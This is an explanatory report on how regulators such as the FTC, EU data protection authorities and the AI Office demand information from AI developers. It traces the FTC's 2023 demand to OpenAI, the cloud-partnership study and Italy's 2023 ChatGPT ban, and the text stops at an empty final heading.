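# How AI developers respond to regulators' demands for information

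## What regulators can demand and how a company can answer

An information demand is a formal request by a public authority for answers, documents or data. Regulators send them to AI developers to find out how a company built a system, what tests it ran and what went wrong after release. The demand usually comes before the regulator has accused anyone, and an accusation may never follow.

Four kinds of authority send most demands for information. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices as well as competition. US state attorneys general enforce state consumer law. Data protection authorities enforce privacy law in European countries and South Korea. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

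Regulators ask developers for information because developers hold nearly all the evidence. Anyone can question a chatbot and save the replies, and if it invents a criminal record for a real person, the saved reply proves that it happened once. But a regulator can't tell from the reply how often this happens across millions of conversations, whether the developer's testers saw it before release, how many people complained, or whether the error comes from the training data (the text and images from which the model learned). Those facts are in the developer's logs, test reports and complaint files.

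In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a demand that illustrates the range of information regulators can seek. *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists the topics as the company's background, its public statements, the development and training of its models, its assessment of risks, and its handling of personal information. An outsider could have researched only the public statements and some of the background.

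### The civil investigative demand

When the FTC suspects that someone is misleading or harming consumers, it can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), which is compulsory, much like a subpoena. A subpoena can require existing documents and spoken testimony, but a CID can also require written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). This matters for AI because if no document describes how a company filtered its training data, the FTC can make the company write one.

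Before a CID goes out, the commissioners who head the FTC pass a resolution authorising compulsory demands in a class of investigation, and a commissioner then signs each demand. Under the statute on CIDs, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–1*, the commissioners cannot delegate the signing to staff. On 21 November 2023 they voted 3–0 for a resolution covering products that involve AI or claim to, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Authorizes Use of Compulsory Process in Artificial Intelligence Investigations* (2023). The resolution lasts ten years, and the FTC announced it as a way to streamline such demands. Staff who want to question an AI company therefore need one commissioner's signature but no new vote.

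The threshold for issuing a civil investigative demand (CID) is low. The FTC needs reason to believe that the recipient may have material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice or an antitrust violation. It does not have to suspect the recipient of wrongdoing, so a supplier or business customer of the suspected company can also receive a CID.

The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it. It must also describe the documents precisely enough for the company to identify them, set a deadline that leaves reasonable time, and name the official who will receive the material. The agency can meet the duty to state the conduct with little detail, because under its own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 2—Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), a copy of the commissioners' resolution is sufficient notice of an investigation's purpose. A developer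 learns little from a resolution as broad as the 2023 one beyond the FTC's interest in AI.

The company then negotiates the demand with FTC staff. It normally has 14 days to meet them, in person or by telephone, and must bring people who know its records and computer systems. Senior staff can change the terms in writing by limiting some requests or moving the deadline. In a post for recipients, the FTC describes narrowing and deferring requests as routine. A company may therefore answer considerably fewer questions than it received, and outsiders rarely learn which ones were dropped.

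If the talks fail, the company can file a petition to quash, which asks the commissioners of the agency that issued the demand to withdraw or narrow it. The company must file within 20 days of receiving the demand, or by the date its answer is due if that is sooner, though staff can grant more time. The petition can be up to 5,000 words, and the commissioners will normally consider only objections that the company already raised with staff. Filing pauses the deadline for the disputed parts of the demand, but the company must keep answering the rest. The commissioners rule within 40 days.

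A company that does not petition in time may lose its objections. In the U.S. District Court's *Report and Recommendation to Enforce CID*, the judge found that the payment processor Complete Merchant Solutions had waived its objections by missing the deadline.

The company must answer each question separately, fully and under oath, unless it objects to the question. Someone responsible for the answers must also swear that the company has submitted all the information the demand covers. The company can withhold privileged material, such as legal advice, but must give the FTC a log of every item withheld, with its date, authors, recipients and the reason for withholding it.

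The FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring a civil investigative demand (CID). It has to petition a federal district court in a place where the company resides, is found or does business. If the judge orders the company to comply and it still refuses, it is in contempt of court. Section 10 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 50) also makes it a crime to defy such an order, with up to a year in prison. The same section covers wilful refusal to hand over documents in the first place. Both crimes require a prosecution and a conviction.

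The FTC can serve a CID on a company abroad, and the federal court in Washington, D.C., can then hear the matter, within the constitutional limits on US courts' jurisdiction.

Few recipients hold out until the FTC takes them to court. In its post the FTC counted 12 court actions over about three years, all filed between 2016 and 2018. Eleven had ended by the time of writing, and in every one either the court enforced the demand or the recipient complied and settled. This record is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the FTC chose which cases to bring, after cooperation had broken down. None of the recipients developed AI models, and apart from the health insurer Humana they were mostly small firms and individuals. A rich developer could prolong a case for much longer.

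The FTC cannot use a CID to shut down a product. It needs a court injunction or an order from its own administrative proceedings. The company can accept such an order in a settlement or fight it through a trial and an appeal. State attorneys general have their own CIDs, with deadlines and penalties that vary by state.

### The 6(b) order

The FTC can also demand information to study an industry when it doesn't suspect any particular company of wrongdoing. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file reports or written answers about their business, practices and relations with other companies. The commissioners can publish parts of the answers where that serves the public interest.

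A 6(b) order follows much of the same procedure as a CID. A commissioner signs it under a resolution, the company meets staff within 14 days, and it has 20 days to petition. The order must contain specific questions and the commissioners set the date for the answers, but there is no alleged violation to describe. The FTC's rules also bar it from using a 6(b) order to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. If staff suspect deception after reading the answers, they need a CID to pursue it.

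A company that ignores the demand can be fined here even without a court order to comply. The FTC sends a notice of default, and if the company does not comply within 30 days, a daily penalty begins to accrue, which the government must sue to collect. Congress set the penalty at $100 a day, and the current maximum is $698, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The White House budget office froze such amounts for 2026 because the government shutdown had left it without the inflation figure it needed (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). A full year of silence after the grace period would cost about $255,000, a negligible sum for a large AI developer. The main pressure comes from the FTC's ability to get a court order here as well, and from the criminal penalty of up to three years in prison for a wilfully false statement in a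 required report.

### Data protection authorities

In Europe, regulators' power to demand information from AI developers comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It covers these developers because their training data and chat logs contain personal information, and it can apply to companies with no office in the EU.

Article 58 of the regulation has two relevant lists of powers. Under the first, which covers investigation, an authority can order a company to provide "any information it requires for the performance of its tasks". It can also audit the company, obtain access to all the personal data it needs to see, and, subject to the country's procedural law, enter premises and inspect equipment. The authority doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing. Its tasks include monitoring new technology, so it can write to the developer of a new chatbot just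 to learn about the product.

The second list contains corrective powers. The authority can warn or reprimand a company, order it to change what it does with personal data or to erase some of it, stop transfers of data to other countries, impose a fine, and ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot can hardly run without processing its users' personal data, so a ban can shut down the service in the authority's country.

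Article 31 requires companies to cooperate with the authority when it asks. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching this duty. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for denying the authority access or defying one of its corrective orders. Ignoring a letter from the authority at least breaches the duty to cooperate, but the wording doesn't make clear which maximum applies, and an authority could argue that silence amounts to denying access. Authorities also consider cooperation when setting fines for other breaches, so even a company with another breach to hide has a reason to cooperate.

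Compared with the FTC's position, the burden of going to court is reversed. The FTC must persuade a judge before anyone suffers for refusing a CID. A European authority can usually issue the order and the fine itself, and the company has to sue if it wants a judge to look at them. (In a few countries the courts impose the fines.)

Each EU country has at least one data protection authority, and a developer with users in every country could in principle receive demands from all of them. To avoid this, the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment, and the company deals only with that authority in those cases. Another authority can still take up a problem confined to its own country, but it must first tell the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to handle the case itself.

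A company's main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices makes the decisions about personal data, according to the definition quoted in Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Opinion on the Notion of Main Establishment*. This definition left it unclear how to treat companies whose European headquarters carry out decisions made in California. The French authority asked the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together, to settle the question. The board's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) concluded that a headquarters counts only if it itself decides why and how the company uses personal data. It must also have the power to put those decisions into effect, as National Law Review's *EDPB Versus Ireland* (2024) reports. If no EU office meets these conditions, there is no lead authority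 and any national authority can act, as the law firm Wiggin points out.

An American or Chinese developer with a European office that makes real decisions deals mostly with a single authority, in a country the developer chose. Otherwise, any authority in the European Union can send it questions or impose bans.

### The powers side by side

Two newer EU laws give the European Commission similar powers. Under the AI Act, it can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Such a request for information (RFI) must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the Commission's *Power to request documentation and information*. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on online platforms, the Commission questions the largest platforms and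 search engines directly.

| Power | Suspicion needed? | Penalty for silence | Penalty for false answers | Can the authority stop the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC: CID | Yes, of a violation, but not necessarily by the recipient | Contempt, once the company defies a court order | Criminal, since answers are under oath | Only with an injunction or after administrative proceedings |
| FTC: 6(b) order | No | Up to $698 a day after notice and 30 days' grace; contempt after a court order | Up to three years in prison | Not through a study |
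| GDPR, Article 58 | No | Fine of up to 2% of turnover, or 4% for denying access | Fine for failure to cooperate; national law can add penalties | Yes, by banning the processing of personal data |
| AI Act, Article 91 | No | Fine | Fine | The Commission can request restriction or withdrawal of a model and fine a refusal |
| DSA | Little: the Commission can ask before it opens a case | Fine, if it asked by formal decision | Fine | Interim measures if urgent; blocking only through a national court |

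The last column is probably the most worrying for a developer with a popular product, because the developer loses users from the first day of a ban, whereas a fine arrives after a long procedure and an appeal.

### The possible responses

Companies have answered information demands in eight main ways:

- Full answer: the company provides everything the authority asked for.
- Narrowed answer: it negotiates a shorter list of questions, or a later date, and answers that.
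- Product change: it alters the system or its terms, for instance with an age check or an opt-out from training, to meet the concern behind the questions.
- Delayed release: it holds back a product or feature in the authority's territory until the questions are settled.
- Change of legal base: it sets up or moves the office that determines which authority is in charge. (This has nothing to do with the "legal basis" that a company needs under the GDPR to process personal data.)
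- Exit: it withdraws the product from the territory, for a time or for good.
- Denial of jurisdiction: it replies that the authority's law does not apply to it, or does not reply at all on that ground.
- Litigation: it asks a court to cancel or narrow the demand or a later decision, or makes the authority sue to enforce it.

Companies can combine these responses freely. A developer can answer every question in writing while its lawyers prepare a challenge, or hold a feature back in Europe and launch it in the United States on schedule. Motives are harder to establish than actions, because often the only evidence is timing. When a company adds an age check three weeks after a demand arrives, the demand may have caused the change, or the company may have been planning it for months.

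### Which cases become public

Most demands and nearly all answers are confidential, so there is little public evidence of how companies respond. FTC investigations are generally nonpublic, and an FTC employee who releases information without authority commits a crime. European data protection authorities publish annual reports, but the GDPR does not require them to name the companies they questioned. A report may list only the types of infringement and measures taken.

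A case can still become public in several ways. Someone may leak the demand, as happened with the FTC's questions to OpenAI in 2023. Akin reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the leak "disappointing" and promised to cooperate. A company may disclose the investigation in a press release or an official filing, after which the FTC may confirm that it exists. The authority may announce an investigation if it thinks doing so is in the public interest, or publish a study or a decision at the end.

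A company can also petition the FTC to quash a demand. The petition goes on the public record, except for any passages the FTC agrees to keep confidential. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash the United States Federal Trade Commission’s Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), for example, gives the date and file number of a demand that the company, which rates the reliability of news sites, received in 2025. A developer that values secrecy therefore has a reason to settle its objections with FTC staff in private, even when those objections are good. The FTC's *Petitions to Quash*, a public list for all industries, has 106 entries. There is no public list of the demands that companies answered without petitioning, so nobody outside the agency can work out what share of recipients object.

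It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether an investigation is still active. The FTC can close one without any public finding. If nobody tells the company that the investigation has closed, FTC rules let it stop preserving documents for the investigation once twelve months have passed since the last letter from staff.

The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. They overrepresent famous companies, because journalists look for leaks about them, and disputes, because petitions, lawsuits and bans leave public documents. A small developer that got a letter, answered it and heard nothing more is almost certainly missing, though such cases may well be the most common. Counting responses in the known cases will overstate the share of lawsuits relative to plain answers.

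## The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI and its study of AI partnerships

On 13 July 2023, *The Washington Post* published a partly redacted copy of a civil investigative demand (CID) that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The 20-page demand contained 49 questions and requests for 17 categories of documents, according to the law firm Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI*. *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls the leak extraordinary.

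The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices", and whether its products exposed consumers to other harm, "including reputational harm", which means a chatbot making false, damaging claims about a real person. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI facing FTC investigation over potentially deceptive business practices* (2023) reports that an AI ethics group had asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI a few months earlier. It isn't clear whether that complaint prompted the demand.

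### What the FTC asked

Search Engine Journal reported that the questions went back to June 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The FTC wanted a list of every website and app the company ran, its top ten customers or licensors, and the third parties with access to its models. It also told OpenAI to suspend any routine destruction of relevant documents, according to the newspaper The National.

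The FTC asked OpenAI for every advertisement or public statement about how capable or accurate its products were, and for any research into what consumers understood about them, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted. It also asked about OpenAI's internal testing and the complaints the company had received. Staff could then compare the public claims with the internal evidence and look for discrepancies, which is how the FTC usually builds a deception case.

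The FTC asked what steps OpenAI had taken to test for, and respond to, its products' capacity to generate "statements about real individuals that are false, misleading, or disparaging". A full answer would have shown whether the company measured how often ChatGPT made things up about people, what rate it found and whether it knew the figure before release. If testers had found a high rate before release, OpenAI had released the product knowing about the problem. If nobody had tested, the company had little basis for any claim about accuracy. The FTC also asked whether OpenAI treated "public figures" differently, and the answer would have shown how much protection the model gave to people without a press office to correct falsehoods about them.

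The FTC also asked for complaints about specific "safety challenges", a phrase it took from the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's March 2023 document on the risks of the GPT-4 model. Those risks include invented facts, bias, disinformation, and help with weapons or hacking. OpenAI had described these risks in general terms, and the complaint files would have shown how often users encountered them.

The FTC also asked about a March 2023 bug that "allowed some users to see titles from another user's chat history" and exposed payment-related information. It wanted to know how many users the bug affected, what categories of information it exposed and what OpenAI did about it. It asked about other security incidents too, including prompt injection, in which someone writes an input that gets a model to ignore its instructions. A complete reply would have listed any incidents that OpenAI had never announced.

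The FTC also asked where OpenAI's training data came from, whether the company had scraped it from websites or bought it, how it vetted the data, and what it did to remove personal information. OpenAI had written in the system card that it removed such information "where feasible", which doesn't specify how much remained. ArentFox Schiff's lawyers thought the FTC might be preparing to argue that people who post on a social network have not agreed to the use of their posts for training a model. That argument would have threatened nearly every developer of large models, since scraping was common.

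A list of training sources would also have interested people outside the FTC. In *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*, Hamilton (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors were already suing OpenAI, alleging that it had used illegal copies of their books. A developer in that position has a practical reason, beyond embarrassment, to worry about leaks from a regulator.

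### OpenAI's reply and Senator Cruz's objection

Sam Altman answered on Twitter the same day. He complained that the leak "does not help build trust" but promised to work with the FTC. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it followed the law and designed its systems "to learn about the world, not private individuals". An FTC spokesperson had no comment.

No answers from OpenAI have become public. The company isn't known to have petitioned to quash the demand, so it probably answered, most likely after negotiating a shorter list of requests with FTC staff. The only public evidence that it cooperated is Altman's promise to do so.

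The political reaction was more combative. The news broke hours after a House hearing at which Republicans accused the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, of harassing Twitter and suing large technology companies arbitrarily. On 11 September Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee that oversees the FTC, sent Khan a four-page letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published. (ChatGPT helped to draft it, Cruz disclosed.)

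Cruz argued that Congress had never authorised the FTC to regulate AI, and that the agency was trying to police speech. He objected in particular to the questions about training data, "disinformation" and "harms of representation", a term for biased portrayals of groups of people. Until then, he wrote, the FTC had acted against harmful uses of products, not their design. He compared the demand to regulating the design of mobile phones to stop unwanted sales calls. He also accused the FTC of making OpenAI "snitch on users" who tried to get round ChatGPT's filters.

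The objection is weak on data security. The FTC has brought scores of cases over poor protection of personal information, and ArentFox Schiff's lawyers read the question about circumventing filters as part of that work. Mintz's lawyers also cite a 2002 case over the drug company Eli Lilly's alleged disclosure of the email addresses of more than 600 people who took Prozac. A leak of chat titles and payment details is similar to those cases. Cruz had a better point about bias and disinformation, because the First Amendment could well limit what the FTC may order a company to do about false or offensive sentences. But at this stage the FTC had only asked questions and had not ordered OpenAI to filter anything.

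Cruz also asked whether, before sending the demand, the FTC had evidence that OpenAI had broken the law. The FTC didn't need any, because the threshold for a CID is low. His question about which resolution had authorised the demand was stronger. The commissioners didn't pass their resolution on AI products until ten weeks after his letter, so staff must have relied on an older one written for another kind of investigation.

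Cruz also wanted to know who had leaked the document. The FTC's inspector general later spent two years investigating 23 possible leaks to the press and could not identify anyone responsible, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary* (2026). The summary does not list the leaks, so it is unclear whether the OpenAI demand was among them.

### No known outcome

As of December 2026, more than three years on, the investigation appears to have produced no public result, such as a complaint, settlement or closing letter, although a brief mention in a court docket or company filing could have gone unnoticed.

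People have sought FTC records on OpenAI through MuckRock, a website that publishes freedom-of-information requests and the replies. Heeter (2023), in *OpenAI Security Practices*, asked for that year's consumer complaints and investigation reports about OpenAI, and the agency sent a final response. In March 2025, Wayne (2025) made a broader request, *FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, for all records of the investigation. Wayne described its subject as "anticompetitive practices" and cited press coverage of both the CID and the later partnership study, mixing up two separate matters. The FTC acknowledged the request and sent an update, but the page showed no released records by the April deadline.

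Even a well-drafted freedom-of-information request would be unlikely to produce OpenAI's answers, because section 21(f) of the FTC Act exempts material that a company supplies under compulsion in an investigation. Consumers' complaints are easier to get. FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) includes one from a customer who accused OpenAI of "deceptive claims about data deletion", a subject the FTC had asked the company about two years earlier.

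The FTC almost certainly did not sue OpenAI or propose a settlement with it on the basis of this demand, since there is no public word of either. The agency publishes proposed settlements for comment, and a lawsuit against OpenAI would have been widely reported.

It is unclear how the FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI ended, or whether it has. OpenAI's answers may have satisfied the staff, who then closed the file without a public letter. The case may have stalled when the FTC's leadership changed in January 2025, or it may still be open. In October 2026, the FTC sent new civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The new demands do not show what happened to the earlier case, though this time the agency confirmed them to reporters, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*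 (2026) records.

The lack of a case does not mean that OpenAI had done nothing wrong. Many FTC investigations end without enforcement, and an agency can drop one because the evidence is weak, the law is uncertain or it has other priorities. The questions may also have done some good, since a company that has to count its complaints and describe its tests under oath may notice problems and fix them. Outsiders would struggle to trace those fixes to the demand.

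### The partnership study

The FTC questioned OpenAI again in January 2024, six months after the leak, when it issued 6(b) orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. This inquiry ended in a public report.

In these deals, a cloud company invests in an AI developer, which commits to spending a large part of the money on that company's cloud services. The FTC wanted to know whether the arrangement gave the biggest technology companies influence over developers that might otherwise compete with them. Fortune (2024) reported that when the study began, Microsoft had never disclosed its total investment in OpenAI.

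The FTC published the text of the orders immediately. It asked for the contracts, the reasons for the deals, each company's influence over its partner's products, prices and staffing, and internal analyses of competition. It also asked for everything the companies had given other governments, including foreign ones, in inquiries on the same subjects. Authorities in Britain and the EU were already looking at Microsoft and OpenAI. One regulator can therefore see what a company told another, which makes inconsistent answers risky.

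The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) gave five companies 45 days to respond, a deadline that expired in March. The companies kept supplying information until September, probably because staff extended the deadline or asked follow-up questions. None of the companies is known to have contested its order.

Staff published their findings on 17 January 2025 in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Much of it was already in the press, including the size of the investments: $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. It was also public that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The new material came from contracts and internal documents:

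- At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. It could not offer its direct customers substantially better models either.
- At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.
- At least one partnership let the companies place employees inside each other's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.
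- One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the partners to share financial and performance data.
- Some of the companies had considered the possibility that a cloud company might buy its partner outright. Others were less receptive to the idea.

At least one of the companies had said publicly that its investment and the cloud spending were separate matters, negotiated by different teams. According to FTC staff, internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the large spending commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. A reporter asking about this may get only the public account, but the FTC can use a 6(b) order to require internal documents.

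The documents also partly supported the concern about smaller rivals. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally, "We are also unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing power to train their models. FTC staff said they didn't know whether this was still true.

### What the FTC withheld

In most of these examples, readers can't tell which company is involved. Federal law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies give the FTC, so staff wrote "one CSP" (cloud service provider) or "at least one partnership" and blacked out whole sentences. Footnotes citing internal documents typically read "Respondent Document Submission", with the details removed. The FTC (2024) had also promised in its cover letter to notify the companies before disclosing anything they marked as confidential.

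Because there are only three cloud companies and two developers, a reader can narrow down which one a term applies to but can seldom be sure. Staff didn't disclose whether the restriction on releasing new models binds OpenAI or Anthropic, which matters a great deal to rivals and customers. They also left out the size of the discounts on computing power, disclosing only that some were significantly larger than certain advertised discounts.

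FTC staff wrote that they knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership in OpenAI. The FTC had ordered both companies to hand over all their agreements, so staff presumably knew the nature of that ownership but could not publish it for confidentiality reasons.

Even so, the public learned more from this study than from the CID, where the leak revealed the FTC's questions but none of OpenAI's answers. The study was narrower, though, because the 6(b) orders covered contracts and competition, not how often ChatGPT defames people or what personal information is in its training data.

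### How the commissioners disagreed

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish the report but split over section 5, a list of "areas to watch" where staff considered how the partnerships might affect competition. For example, cloud companies might favour their partners when computing power is scarce, or a developer might find it too expensive to change providers. Khan went further than her staff, saying in the FTC's press release that the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need.

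The two Republican commissioners dissented in part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) praised the "valuable insights" from company documents but called section 5 speculation and advised readers to skip it. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three deals between five companies could not support broad conclusions about the industry. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) agreed and suggested that a future study might look at whether contracts between AI companies restrict free speech.

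Ferguson's criticism is partly fair. FTC staff wrote that the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work, and that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. But they presented section 5 as a list of questions, and the information behind it was new. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion and Finds Nothing* is harder to defend. It treats the lack of disturbing findings as clearing the companies, although the FTC was not judging whether they had broken the law.

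Ferguson became the FTC's chair three days after the report came out. He had warned in his statement that the agency must not "charge headlong to regulate AI", but it continued to demand information from companies under him. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to send 6(b) orders to seven companies about companion chatbots.

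## OpenAI and the Italian data protection authority, 2023 to 2026

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, also acted on the March 2023 bug that exposed ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details. On 30 March, ten days after the bug, its president signed an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante did not send its main list of questions until five days later.

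Far more is public about OpenAI's answers in Italy than about its answers to the FTC. The decision that ended the Garante's investigation, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), summarises the Italian answers at length, with some passages blacked out.

### The ban and ChatGPT's withdrawal

The bug was fairly small, affecting 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including up to 440 people in Italy. Press reports about it led the Garante to look at the whole service, and the Garante based its order on four wider concerns. OpenAI hadn't told people that it collected their data to train its models, and it had no apparent legal basis for doing so. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did nothing to check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

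The order gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply and to supply anything else in its defence, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, where the service had about 1.8 million monthly users, and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate.

OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its top managers spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April. On 6 and 7 April the company sent letters asking the board to lift the ban. On 11 April the board issued a second order, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which said it would suspend the ban once OpenAI met seven conditions, due by 30 April. Two further conditions had later deadlines.

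### The nine conditions

OpenAI described its response to each condition in letters to the Garante between April and September 2023:

| Condition | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trains models on their data and what rights they have | Published a privacy policy that covers training, with more in its help centre |
| 2. Let people in Italy, including non-users, object to training on data obtained from third parties | Added an online form for objections and deletion requests, open to users across Europe |
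| 3. Let people correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by email or through the same form, and continued to research ways to correct errors |
| 4. Show users the notice before they register, and show it to existing users when they return | Put links on the home, log-in and registration pages, and in a window for existing users |
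| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object to training on their chats | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Add an age gate that excludes minors according to the age they declare | Blocked new users who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
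| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start it by 30 September | Submitted five options on 31 May, and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Ran a newspaper interview, newspaper notices and a web page, without agreeing the content first |

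OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT became available again in Italy after about four weeks. The Garante accepted somewhat less than it had asked for. It had wanted an age gate that excluded minors, but OpenAI's gate admitted teenagers who said they had a parent's permission. OpenAI also gave people a way to complain about false statements ChatGPT made about them, but no reliable way to correct the model.

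OpenAI conceded that the Garante had prompted at least one of these changes. At a hearing in April 2024, it confirmed that non-users had no way to opt out of training until the Garante intervened. It also told the Garante that the regulator's guidance had improved how the models handle personal data, but it was asking for leniency at the time and so had a reason to give credit. Some of the changes applied beyond Italy. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions an opt-out form for people across the EU. The age verification was only for users in Italy.

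The Garante also left the hard decision about how to verify users' ages to OpenAI. It declined to choose among options that included Italy's public digital identity system, credit card checks and software that estimates age, and told OpenAI that the choice was the company's responsibility. OpenAI chose Yoti, which estimates a user's age from a selfie, reads an identity document or checks a credit card, and gives OpenAI only the result. OpenAI maintained that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification and that it had complied voluntarily.

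OpenAI's information campaign did not satisfy the Garante. On the day of the deadline, the newspaper *La Repubblica* ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI bought space in that paper and *La Stampa*. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not cleared the content with it. OpenAI offered to add television and radio messages, but in June the Garante found the plans inadequate and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. OpenAI later said that it had no marketing department at the time and that any failure came from misreading the order.

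### What OpenAI told the Garante

The Garante sent OpenAI two formal requests for information while they were arguing over the conditions. On 4 April 2023 it asked how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13, and what had happened with the bug. OpenAI replied on 19 May. On 6 October the Garante asked for more information, and OpenAI answered on 20 November with six documents attached.

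Some of OpenAI's answers were informative. It said that more than 99% of the data for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns language from a large amount of text, came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The rest was licensed or came from OpenAI. The company wrote that it couldn't exclude all personal information in advance, because the models needed some of it to learn how language works and to answer users' questions. Other answers were less informative. When the Garante asked whether OpenAI used particular techniques to find names, places and dates in its training text, the company referred it back to an earlier description of its safeguards.

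The most damaging information OpenAI gave the Garante was the dates of its own documents. Under the GDPR, a company must have a legal basis before it starts to use personal data. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, which allows a company to use data without consent unless people's rights outweigh its reasons. To show that it had weighed the two, OpenAI sent a risk assessment whose first draft was dated 24 February 2023, and an undated assessment of its legitimate interest. It later confirmed that it had completed the first draft of the second assessment on the same day. Both drafts came nearly three months after ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, and the Garante concluded that OpenAI had launched the service without documenting a legal basis for training.

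OpenAI argued that the GDPR didn't apply at first because it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and that the law began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered the product and used it as a service. The Garante replied that the test is whether the company intended to offer a service, and that OpenAI had shown this intention by opening a free, easy-to-use website to the whole world. The Garante's argument seems better, because if the law applied only after a product became popular, a developer could never know in advance when its duties began.

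### The European taskforce and its questionnaire

Other European authorities also had questions for OpenAI, which had no EU office in early 2023 and so could not deal with a single lead authority. The company told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees at the time and received requests from many authorities within a very short period. On 13 April 2023, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set up a ChatGPT taskforce so that national authorities could share information about their cases.

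The taskforce wrote a common questionnaire, which several authorities sent to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, the questionnaire covers the legal basis for using data, what OpenAI tells people, security, how long OpenAI keeps data, and people's rights. The EDPB annexed it to its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, published on 24 May 2024. The law firm Philip Lee says the annex contains five pages of detailed questions.

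Regulators rarely publish questions like these while investigations are still open. Any developer planning to launch a chatbot in Europe can now check, before an authority asks, whether it could answer them. The Garante sent its first request nine days before the taskforce existed, so that request can't have been based on the common list.

The report also gives preliminary views on the law. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* describes them as the board's first official views on how the GDPR applies to AI. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to produce language, not necessarily accurate information. But it said users are likely to believe the answers anyway, so warning them isn't enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule. The Decoder reports that the taskforce wanted OpenAI at least to consider excluding some sources and types of data when copying text from websites, and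 deleting or anonymising personal data before training.

### The move to Ireland

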